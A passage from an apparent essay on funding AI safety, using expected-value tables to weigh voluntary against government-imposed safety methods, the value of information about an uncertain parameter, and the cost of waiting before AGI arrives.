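| Type of method | If g is 0.2 | If g is 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
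| Companies adopt it unprompted | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Governments must impose it | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Whichever is better, if she knows g | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If the donor can fund only one, she should choose the methods that companies will adopt. But someone who controlled all the money in the field shouldn't spend everything on them, because returns diminish. With logarithmic returns and equal costs, the best split is proportional to the averages, with 60% going to these methods and 40% to the others. A small donor should look at what others already fund. If the field spends 80% of its money on methods that companies will adopt, her gift will do more good if it goes to the other methods.

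By the same reasoning, an organisation can specialise while the field as a whole does not. MIRI can devote itself to pursuing a halt partly because other groups work on safety methods and modest laws. Spreading money still leaves some risk, because a race between the United States and China could defeat a treaty, discourage companies from slowing down and draw in a well-staffed government agency.

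The table also shows that learning g before choosing would raise the average value of the donor's money from 0.6 to 0.7. She could therefore spend up to a seventh of her budget to find out g and be no worse off. With a budget of $10 million, that is about $1.4 million.

Knowing g is worth less when the options are closer in value. Suppose she is instead choosing between raising g and raising d, with d and w both at 0.3. If g is 0.2, she should raise g, which is worth 0.42. If g is 0.6, she should raise d, which is worth 0.54. If she doesn't know g, she should raise d, which is worth 0.46 on average. Knowing g would raise that average to 0.48, a gain worth only about 4% of her budget, or $400,000.

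These are upper limits, because nobody can tell the donor the exact value of g. Research can still help when people's estimates differ enough to change the decision, as Cotton-Barratt found with his own survey. More exercises like RAND's would be a fairly cheap way to learn how officials might act. The donor could also wait for events that will happen anyway, such as the votes on AI in the new Congress or how the United States and China handle their next incident.

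Waiting is risky because AGI might arrive first. If the chance of that within a year is 15%, money that would be worth 0.7 after waiting is worth just under 0.6 today, so waiting is slightly worse than choosing now, even if the year would reveal g perfectly. If the chance is 5%, the money is worth about 0.67, and waiting could be better. She could also spend most of her money now and keep the rest, since diminishing returns make the last dollars she spends this year the least useful.
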